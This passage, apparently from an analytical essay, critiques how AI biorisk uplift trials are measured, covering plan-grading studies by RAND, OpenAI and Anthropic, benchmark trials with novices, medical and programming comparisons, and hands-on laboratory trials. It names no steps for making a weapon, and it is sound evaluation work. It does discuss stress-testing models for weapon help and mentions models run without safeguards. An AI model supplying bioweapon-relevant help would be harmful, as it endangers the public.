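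That is very different from drafting an acquisition plan from scratch in two days, so a plan score may be a poor measure of this sort of help. The cases also provide no outcome for checking the plan scores. They have no comparison group, and Anthropic did not take them as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

### Why the results are hard to compare

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic, Claude 4 trials |
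|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote | Teams of three researchers | 50 experts and 50 students, alone | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to 5 hours | Up to two days |
| AI system | Two models with safeguards | GPT-4, without refusals for experts only | Claude without safeguards |
| What they wrote | Plan for a whole attack | Answers to five separate tasks | Plan for acquiring a weapon |
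| Scoring | Experts' overall judgement, 1 to 9 | Rubric, 1 to 10 | Rubric, plus a count of critical failures |
| Result with AI | 0.22 points lower | Accuracy 0.88 higher (experts), 0.25 higher (students) | 2.53 times the control score (Opus 4) |

Anthropic presented its result as an update to RAND's, arguing that models had improved a great deal between 2023 and mid-2025 and were now "showing clearer warning signs of contributing to biorisk". Better models very likely explain part of the difference between the two results, but we can't tell how much, because almost everything else in the table changed too. OpenAI was more cautious in explaining why its result differed from RAND's, and listed its special model, larger sample, different rubric and shorter tasks as possible reasons.

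A trial's time limit may strongly affect its results. One of RAND's cells remarked that its assistant "just saves time" and had nothing that wasn't in the literature. Over seven weeks, a control team can find the same papers, and the time saved may hardly show in the plan. With a two-day limit, an assistant that only saves time lets people cover more of the rubric. Testing specialists call such a test speeded, because its scores partly reflect how fast people work. If the threat model is an attacker who can take a year, a two-day trial could overstate what AI adds. In OpenAI's study, only two of the 100 participants ran out of time and GPT-4 made nobody faster, which is some evidence against this worry, at least for short tasks. But an acquisition plan is a bigger job, and giving a control group more time would test whether the limit matters there.

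### A ratio of scores

The "2.53-fold uplift" for Claude Opus 4 is a ratio of average scores. The risk ratio defined earlier instead compares the shares of people who succeed, so the figure does not mean that the model made success two and a half times as likely.

In an invented example, graders mark plans out of 100, and the control group averages 20 while the AI group averages 50, a ratio of 2.5. Replacing 20 points' worth of items that nobody got right with items that everybody gets right would raise the same plans' averages to 40 and 70, and the ratio would fall to 1.75. Replacing 10 points that everyone had earned with 10 that nobody could earn would instead lower the original averages to 10 and 40, and the ratio would rise to 4.

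| Rubric | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 20 hard points replaced by easy ones | 40 | 70 | 30 | 1.75 |
| 10 easy points replaced by hard ones | 10 | 40 | 30 | 4 |

The ratio between two groups' scores depends on where the rubric sets zero, so moving that point changes the ratio even though the plans and everyone's chance of making a weapon stay the same. A plan that scores 0 doesn't have zero of some natural quantity, unlike a group with no successes, which does have a success rate of zero.

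The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on the control group. If that group averages 50 out of 100, the ratio cannot exceed 2, since even perfect plans would score 100. A result of 2.53 therefore implies that the control group earned less than 40% of the available points. As ordinary search tools improve and control scores rise, the highest possible ratio will fall, even if the AI groups get closer to full marks.

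Reporting the difference of 30 points would solve the problem of the zero but wouldn't measure a plan's chance of success. An average of 50 could come from ten plans that each score 50, none of which would work, or from five perfect plans and five worthless ones. In the second case, the average hides the fact that five plans would work, which is what matters most to anyone worried about weapons.

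OpenAI tried to deal with this by counting the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. On almost every task, more people did so with GPT-4, though not significantly more. Counting people above a cut-off is closer to a risk ratio, but somebody has to choose the cut-off. OpenAI pointed out that in principle only a 10 meant success at the step. But very few people scored even a 9, except on the first task, so it settled on 8 as a level that merited concern. Nobody knows what share of the people who scored at least 8 could have gone on to do the work.

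### Agreement among graders

If two experts give the same plan very different scores, the scores are a poor measure of the plan, so the first thing to check in any grading scheme is whether the graders agree. RAND's eight adjudicators first scored the plans before they met, which is the right way to find out. Mouton and colleagues write that the adjudicators were in general agreement on most plans from the start and that discussion changed the scores only modestly, but they give no statistic for the agreement. Scores also fell by more than half a point on average, which is over twice the 0.22-point difference between the groups. An equal fall for everybody would leave the comparison intact, but if discussion lowered one group's scores even a little more than the other's, it could produce a gap of that size by itself.

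OpenAI had one specialist from Gryphon score the answers, a second expert confirm the scores, and a language model check them again. The experts did not know who had used GPT-4, a precaution that the RAND report doesn't mention. Confirming a score is weaker evidence than reaching the same score independently, because it is easy to accept a number that looks reasonable.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the experts share a view. RAND's panel included a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people who had worked in biotechnology investment, and six of the eight had doctorates. They were well placed to spot nonsense, but they can't have learned from experience which plausible plans work, because hardly any such experience exists. OpenAI's graders compared answers with a "gold-standard" version of each task, but that was also a document written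 by experts, from the same firm as the main grader.

Graders may score a plan too high because a step that always goes wrong for beginners looks fine on paper. They may also score a plan too low because it takes a crude route that would work but that an expert would never choose. OpenAI's separate innovation score was meant to credit solutions the rubric did not cover, but scores were low across the board, possibly because participants stuck to methods they already knew to be reliable.

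### What counts as a fatal error

An attack takes several steps, and one bad step can ruin it. But an ordinary rubric adds up points, so strength in one part of a plan makes up for weakness in another. The three organisations dealt with this problem differently.

RAND scores a plan's viability as the geometric mean of its operational and biological scores, which penalises lopsided plans, but only mildly. One cell with AI scored 4.50 for its operation but 1.25 for its biology, which the adjudicators found thin and partly wrong. Its geometric mean is 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. A plan with flawless operations (9) and unworkable biology (1) would get a viability score of 3, the same as a plan that scores 3 on both, even though no change to the operation could make the first plan succeed, while the second has flaws that its authors might repair.

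OpenAI graded more strictly. If an answer missed an early step, OpenAI gave it no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, reasoning that the early failure would have prevented them. Walsh objected that someone who slips once at the beginning and gets everything else right ends up with about the same score as someone who knows nothing. OpenAI's rule is reasonable if the score is supposed to predict whether the answer would work as written, but it is misleading as a measure of what the person knows.

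The rule can also make a little help look like a lot. Suppose a task has ten steps worth a point each, and a participant gets only the second wrong. He scores 1, but if a chatbot supplies that step, he scores 10. The jump accurately reflects the change in the plan if he would never have found the missing step himself. In practice, he might have found it the first time the work went wrong.

Anthropic counted critical failures separately from the points, which makes its results easier to interpret, but an average number of failures doesn't show the chance of success. In the virology trial, the average fell by about a third, from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. If any one failure would stop the work, most protocols in both groups were useless, and one could conclude that little had changed.

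A simple model gives a different picture. Assume that failures fall on protocols at random and independently of each other, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *m* failures, the share of protocols that have none is then *e*⁻ᵐ:

With Opus 4.6: *e*⁻⁶·⁶ ≈ 0.14%, or about 1 protocol in 735

With Mythos Preview: *e*⁻⁴·³ ≈ 1.4%, or about 1 protocol in 74

On this assumption, cutting the average number of failures by a third makes a clean protocol ten times as likely. The assumption is probably wrong, since people who make one bad mistake tend to make others. There may also be a step that nobody gets right with either model, in which case the chance of a clean protocol is zero in both groups. The published averages are consistent with either a tenfold increase or no change. Distinguishing the two would require the number of failures in each protocol and a list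 of which failures they were.

Whether an error is fatal also depends on who follows the plan. Anthropic said the Claude 4 models' errors would have stopped "many actors", which leaves room for others who would notice and correct them. A trained biologist may see at once that a step can't be right, while a beginner may lose months to it or ask the chatbot what went wrong. A grader therefore has to mark the plan with a particular kind of user in mind.

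### Length and polish

Language models write fluently and at length. If graders reward fluency or length, the AI group will score higher even when its plans are no more workable. That difference in scores would be what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, because it is unrelated to the danger the trial is meant to measure.

In OpenAI's trial, answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. The team suggested that a difference in habits might explain this. A model puts everything into its answer, whereas a person searching the internet doesn't always write down a detail, even after finding it and deciding that it matters. A rubric that gives points for details on the page can't distinguish someone who failed to find a detail from someone who didn't bother to record it. The version of GPT-4 that only the experts had was even wordier than the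 standard one, listing 18 items instead of 10 in one example. The experts' gain in completeness was also twice the students'. That fits the explanation, though the experts also faced no refusals and knew better what to ask.

Blind grading doesn't solve this problem. Graders aren't told which plans were written with a chatbot's help, but the style is still there, and a grader who has read many chatbot answers may recognise it.

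RAND's results are evidence against the idea that fluent AI text raises experts' scores. The plans its teams wrote with AI scored no higher than plans written without it, and one team that was pleased with its assistant received the lowest score of the 12 in the main experiment. Either the experts weren't swayed by fluent text, or the teams had rewritten it over seven weeks until little of the style was left. Fluency could still raise scores in other trials, because two-day trials leave less time for rewriting and the models of 2025 and 2026 write better than those of 2023.

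Researchers could fairly easily measure how wording affects scores by giving graders two versions of the same plan, one in its author's words and one reworded by a model with no new content. They could also have participants fill in a fixed form with a word limit, or question participants about their plans afterwards. OpenAI called for further work on whether the gain in completeness it found was real.

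### The case for grading plans

Supporters of these trials can reasonably answer much of this, since they don't claim that a plan is a weapon. Anthropic called text-based trials "imperfect proxies" that leave out practical skill, materials and persistence, and claimed only that they show AI could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called planning necessary but not sufficient and compared it to planning to win an Olympic medal.

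If planning is necessary, outright failure in a trial is informative under Barnett and Thiergart's condition from the previous section. A group that can't produce a workable plan even with an unrestricted model is some way from having a working weapon.

An attacker needs a correct method by the end of the project, but the trials ask for a complete written one by a deadline. People often start practical projects with bad plans and improve them as things go wrong. A plan with four critical failures on the second day is therefore weaker evidence of safety if its author could have found three of them by trying it, and stronger evidence if trying it would not reveal the errors, or if the errors would injure or expose the author.

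The errors may therefore be the most useful thing a plan trial produces. An average score of 50 has no obvious meaning outside the rubric. But if nearly every control plan fails at a certain step and most plans written with AI get past it, AI may be removing a particular barrier. Researchers can then test whether the step is as hard in practice as it is on paper, perhaps with a harmless task that requires the same skill. Walsh made a similar suggestion about RAND's plans, none of which seemed likely to succeed. He pointed out that the reasons might have differed between teams with and without AI, and that comparing them could show where preventive measures would do the most good.

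Outsiders can rarely do this analysis because a rubric for such a task is close to a set of instructions. OpenAI withheld its rubric and most of its tasks for that reason, and Anthropic has described its own rubric only in outline. OpenAI did publish its raw data, so readers can rerun its statistics, but they can't see how many points were easy to earn, whether graders credited the sort of detail a chatbot supplies unasked, or which mistakes counted as critical. An independent reviewer who agreed to keep the rubric secret could check all three.

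## What changes when people take the same tests as the model?

Written plans need graders, whose judgement is hard to check, while benchmark questions usually come with an answer key. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a trial that gave people the benchmark tests developers give to models, and let some of those people use AI. All the work was "in silico", meaning on a computer. The team came from Scale AI, an American company that tests AI models, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley.

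### Eight benchmarks and 57 novices

All 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, who had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months on six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The team randomly assigned each of them to a condition and to a longer task, usually just one. Time limits ran from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for a multi-part virology design problem.

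In the AI condition, participants could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. In the control condition, they could search the web with AI summaries turned off.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as scores rise. On a test about practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, which is 4 times the accuracy but about 6 times the odds.

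The AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was the 13-hour problem, where the control group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everybody a published paper that described the relevant method. They suspect that this left participants to read the right literature rather than search for it, and that AI would have helped most with the search. The instructions for human participants also left out a section by mistake.

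Ten people made nearly 400 of the roughly 450 attempts, going by the number of questions and participants the paper lists for each benchmark. Each of them worked both with and without AI, which is a good way to cancel out differences in ability, but the alternation wasn't random, and the results are better evidence of how these ten people did on many questions than of how novices do in general. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials for having only 8 to 10 participants, but their own trial had no more than that for the written questions.

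The scoring was strict as well. On several tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five statements would get the whole set right about 3% of the time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about experiments that have gone wrong, the control group scored 5.1% and the AI group 27.7%. If the attempts were split evenly, the control group got about three answers right out of 60, and one more would have cut the ratio between the groups' scores from 5.4 to about 4. The AI group also scored higher when the team gave partial credit, so the strict scoring does not explain the gain.

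### The same questions, the same doubts

This is the clearest example of an uplift trial that still has the proxy problem. The team added human participants and a control group but kept the benchmark as the outcome. If a virology quiz is a poor measure of the ability to cause mass harm when a model takes it, the same is true when a novice takes it with the model's help.

If the participants had only copied the model's answers, the AI group's score would equal the model's own, and the trial would be the old benchmark plus a measurement of how well people do with a search engine. That measurement is useful because critics sometimes say that anyone could look up a benchmark's answers. The control group scored 5.1% on the virology test, which shows that these novices could not.

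Having a control group corrects less well for leaked answers. Two of the eight benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, were public, and a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early for this reason. Both groups have access to answers on the web, but if a model had memorised answers during training, only the AI group would benefit, and the team would count that benefit as uplift. This is less likely to happen with the unpublished tests.

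The comparison with experts shows how much the questions leave out. Experts had taken four of the benchmarks without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. Part of the novices' advantage may be due to time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question on which a novice could spend an hour and a half. But even if the comparison were perfectly fair, it would be strange to conclude that an English graduate with a chatbot would outperform a virologist in the laboratory, because virologists have skills that the test doesn't measure.

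Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial, like those in OpenAI's, gave answers and did no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues therefore go further than their results support when they write that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". They also call the transfer to physical laboratories an urgent open question. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a laboratory trial published in the same month found no significant uplift for novices.

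Their claim about safeguards has a similar weakness. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But the figure comes from a language model's coding of what participants wrote, so it is the share who didn't complain. The same coding recorded refusals by an AI model for 22% of participants in the control condition, who weren't supposed to use one. Also, a model that answers an exam question about laboratory technique might still refuse to help with a weapon.

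### What reached the users

On several tests in the trial, the models did better alone than the people who were using them, which no benchmark could have shown.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

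On the molecular biology test, someone who pasted each question into a good model and copied the reply would have scored nearly twice as high as the novices did. The models answered from a single prompt, whereas the novices had up to 90 minutes, the web and several models. Having several models may have been part of the problem, because the novices couldn't tell which was best, and about half of them expressed uncertainty when the models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the novices' clear win on Humanity's Last Exam to the value of going back and forth with a model on open-ended problems, but the win is hard to interpret because that was the benchmark with the leaked questions.

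Most participants (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, but a novice who can't judge an answer may well replace a right one with a wrong one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants were also poor at judging when they were right. Those with AI who said they were completely certain were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for equally certain participants in the control group.

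How much it helps to tell people to defer to the model depends on how accurate the model is. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, on the problem that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Doctors had the same problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), where 46 physicians made 736 decisions with help from a model that was wrong on some questions. The invitations hadn't told them about these errors. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

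### Medical advice for the public

A much larger trial found a wider gap (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier. The team recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each of three groups could talk to a different model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

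The models did very well when they received the whole scenario and answered alone. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

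The control group did better at naming a relevant condition than any of the three groups with AI, and its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people with AI. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

Because the team kept the conversations, it could see where information was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. Participants also often failed to pick out the correct conditions from the model's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the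 model's suggestions at random.

Results on the usual tests did not predict this. Bean and colleagues picked out the medical exam questions that dealt with the same conditions, and found cases where a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the scenario. They also replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did well on different scenarios. This matters for biology because researchers might be tempted to use simulated novices to avoid the cost of an uplift trial.

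One likely reason AI helped Zhang's novices but not Bean's is that Bean's participants could do more without it. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, which participants may have recognised from their own lives, while few people have any experience of virology. The form of the task may matter as much. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's problem and a well-formed question. Bean's participants had to work out what to ask, whereas Zhang's received questions written by experts, many with the possible answers attached.

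A would-be attacker with a failed experiment has no question sheet listing the relevant details. He has to notice them and describe them before the model can help. A trial that uses benchmark questions skips this step, where people can fail to get the model's help, and in that respect it could overstate uplift.

### Experienced programmers

Better-qualified users don't necessarily close the gap. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with experienced software developers run at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

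Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether the developers could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Even after the study, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The trial had no condition in which a model did the same tasks alone, so it doesn't measure quite the same gap as the other two. It contradicts the inference that a model with impressive benchmark scores will give useful help. METR's *Research Update* (2025) supplies part of the missing comparison. On 18 real tasks from two large projects, AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps by themselves) often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. A benchmark that only checks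 whether code works would have counted those attempts as successes.

Becker and colleagues contrast their result with another trial with human participants, in which programmers wrote a very basic web server to pass a set of automatic tests and AI sped them up by 56%. AI helped on this short, self-contained exercise but slowed programmers down on real work, though the two trials also differed in their programmers and AI tools. This should worry anyone who designs a surrogate task for biology, where the real work is harder to study directly than it is in software.

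The slowdown may already be out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger and calls its data an unreliable guide. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A participant in the first trial describes doing this too in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the original slowdown may also partly reflect which tasks people submitted.

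In biology trials, researchers assign the tasks, so participants can't withhold any. But the trials still need people who are willing to be in the control group, and those who have come to depend on AI may be the least willing. They may also be the people AI helps most.

### Will the gap last?

Benchmark scores often greatly overstate what users get from a model, and these trials correct that error. Scale AI concludes in its summary of the Zhang study that "model capability alone does not determine risk", and the evidence from biology, medicine and programming is consistent on this point.

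However, the correction applies to particular people using particular models, and people can get better at using them. Much of the gap in the Zhang study would have closed if the novices had known which model to trust and when to stop second-guessing it, which isn't difficult to teach. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains from them. This is weak evidence, because METR's own trial had shown how badly people judge such gains, and people who get more out of the tools may use them more. Still, low uplift among people who are new to AI is a poor reason to expect low uplift from the same model in two years.

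Better models could widen or narrow the gap between what models score alone and what people score with their help. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the latest models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test at 55% to 61%, about twice what Zhang's novices scored with 2025 models. If users' scores rise more slowly than models' scores, the gap will grow even as uplift increases. Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer models would help real users more or only widen the gap.

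Agents may matter more than either, because they require less communication between the person and the model. An agent that can open the files and run the code doesn't depend on a user to describe the problem accurately, and it can act on its own answer without first persuading anyone. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 agent sessions by seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. On tasks that an agent can finish by itself, a test of the model alone may again be a fair guide to what its user can get done, and we would learn less from adding people to the test than we did in 2025.

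That would still not show that the test measures the ability to make a weapon. Agents also close the gap only where the work is digital. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice that a result looks wrong and describe it to the model, which brings back the problem Bean's patients had in describing their symptoms.

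## What does a trial measure when novices work in a real laboratory?

In laboratory trials, unlike tests based on written plans or quizzes, participants do the work by hand and instruments measure what they have made. The largest such trial ran in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at Active Site, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in synthetic biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the main sequence of tasks. The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, so the result started an argument about which kind of test was misleading.

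### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the techniques. They worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received hourly pay, plus a bonus if they completed the study. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and received new ones as they came out. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked AI for the control group, including AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask anyone for technical help or study the tasks at home. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. In the exit survey, only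 four control participants reported using AI for help with the study, so the secret use that worried the experts in Paskov's interviews was probably rare.

Participants had five tasks. The warm-up was to measure out very small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were to keep human cells alive and multiplying (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into a specified design (molecular cloning), and get cells to produce a harmless virus. The last was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team stated the goal of each task but gave no method. Participants had to find one, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

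Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had used AI. The criteria were numerical, such as the share of cells still alive, so the length and polish of a chatbot's writing could not inflate the scores as they can with written plans.

The success rate for this task depends on the threshold the researchers chose as well as on participants' skill. After the trial, but before they knew which results belonged to which group, the researchers cut the required yield of virus to a fifth of the original figure. This was a sensible correction, because they had given participants too little material for the original target to be realistic. They based the new target on what their own staff could achieve.

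### What the trial found

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
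| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could reverse the main result. Hong and colleagues also say the trial was underpowered, meaning too small to detect anything but a large effect at such low success rates.

The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026). On average, they had expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25. The trial did not rule out that ratio, which lies inside its confidence interval, but it did rule out the forecast for the AI group. At a 27% completion rate, about 21 of the 77 novices in that group would have finished, but four did.

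The strongest sign of uplift on a single task was in cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was 1.25 times the control group's. This result just missed the usual threshold for significance (*P* = 0.059). It was significant (*P* = 0.025) when the team counted only the 128 people who had attended nearly every session. But that analysis excludes people based on what they did after random assignment, so the assignment protects less well against other differences between the groups. The team also tested four single tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19%. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, which makes a real effect on this task more believable.

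After the trial, the team pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that treats them as examples of a wider family of tasks. The model allows for differences in ability between participants and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task in the family by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

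The model also estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. This is a standard and often useful way to handle sparse data, but it assumes that the tasks have something in common. If AI is good at explaining how to keep cells alive and bad at choosing pieces of DNA, success at the first is weak evidence about the second.

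The figure for a typical task also depends on how difficult that task is. In cell culture, AI raised the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8, but the ratio of success rates was only 1.25 because more than half of the control group succeeded. If 5% of people could do a task unaided, the same change in odds would raise the success rate to between 8% and 9%, a ratio of about 1.7. An upper limit of 2.62 for tasks like these five therefore doesn't apply to harder ones.

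### Partial progress

More people with AI got part of the way through the tasks. Hong and colleagues broke the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last one of the cloning task. In a further analysis of how far people got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

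The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A group that starts more tasks therefore tends to stay ahead for several steps. The team had registered one milestone per task in advance, and the AI group was ahead on all of them except the one for virus production.

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further in a trial may be more likely to succeed eventually, even if the trial ended before they finished. This inference might fail because, as in the example of the 1,000 attackers, passing one stage with AI may not give people the competence that the next stage requires.

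The published percentages allow a rough check of whether people who pass one stage with AI do as well at the next as people who pass without it. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus needed only the cloning task to complete the core sequence. Nine people in the control group and 14 in the AI group produced the virus. Five of the nine also completed the cloning task, but only four of the 14 did. We would expect this if AI had helped weaker participants produce the virus and they then failed at another task. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, and it could also reflect the models' particular unreliability on the cloning task. Still, the results don't support the assumption that people who passed a stage with AI will do equally well at the next.

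### What made the tasks a surrogate

Hong and colleagues are open about the distance between their trial and the work it models. They and Active Site name these differences:

- The virus was harmless. It can't replicate by itself, and scientists generally consider it simpler to make than influenza.
- The laboratory was already fully equipped.
- Participants did not have to acquire any materials from outside.
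- The cloning task was simpler than cloning in real projects.
- The tasks were separate, and participants never joined them into one project.

The last difference was partly a safety measure. The team chose tasks with biologically unrelated materials, so nobody practised a complete route to a dangerous product. OpenAI had done something similar in its planning trial by basing each task on a different agent. Because the laboratory tasks were separate, mistakes did not carry over from one to the next. Someone who did the cloning task badly could still receive good DNA from the team for virus production. In a single project, a poor product from one stage would go into the next, and the worker might not find out for weeks.

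The trial measured the effect of AI on separate laboratory skills. The paper concludes that its results can't show whether participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project of this kind.

Active Site deliberately made the conditions very challenging, and some of them made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants had 156 hours, could not study in the evenings, and could not email anyone who knew the techniques. A patient attacker could take a year and ask a question on a forum without saying why.

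We can't tell whether the trial's conditions make it overstate or understate uplift. An equipped laboratory removes obstacles for both groups, including any that AI would have helped with. A ban on outside help makes AI more valuable, because the control group can't ask other people instead. A deadline favours whatever saves time, so the six days that AI saved in cell culture might matter in an eight-week trial but be irrelevant to somebody with no deadline. Each condition could change the success rates a lot and the ratio between them only slightly, or the reverse.

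### Smaller laboratory studies

Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very small (ten participants at most), or short, or both. They cite work by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Anthropic's pilot dates from 2024 and is now mostly of historical interest because that year's models are so far behind current ones. According to the Hindustan Times article, the UK institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That result concerns written instructions, so it has the same limits as the planning trials.

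The Los Alamos pilot is useful because its report details what went wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of the American government laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. They spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, and anyone who failed could try once more.

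Three people with AI and one without finished at the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. According to the table of individual results, four people with AI and three without had finished after two attempts. A chemical test confirmed the protein in three cases with AI and two without. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so it is hard to say how the control group would have done with the internet alone.

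The researchers learned more from watching people work than from the counts. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model with voice and video. It kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They also found the voice and video distracting and tended to go back to text. The o1 model seemed to fix the red-button problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. None of these problems would show up in a benchmark of text questions.

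Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a good laboratory task has to be safe, representative of a threat model, divisible into parts, and objective to score. They also want it to be "resolving", meaning that hardly anyone can do it without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, there is little room for AI to improve on it. They judged their own task too easy. Active Site's core sequence was too hard, and so few people in either group completed it that little could be learned from comparing them. Researchers need a task of intermediate difficulty, and they can't be sure they have one until novices have tried it.

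As a remedy, they suggest starting with a task that fits the threat model and adding obstacles, such as a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. That could make a trial better at detecting help from AI. But if researchers add obstacles until the control group fails, they are partly choosing the size of the effect. The result would then show that AI can help people past those obstacles, but we would still need to know how often an attacker meets them.

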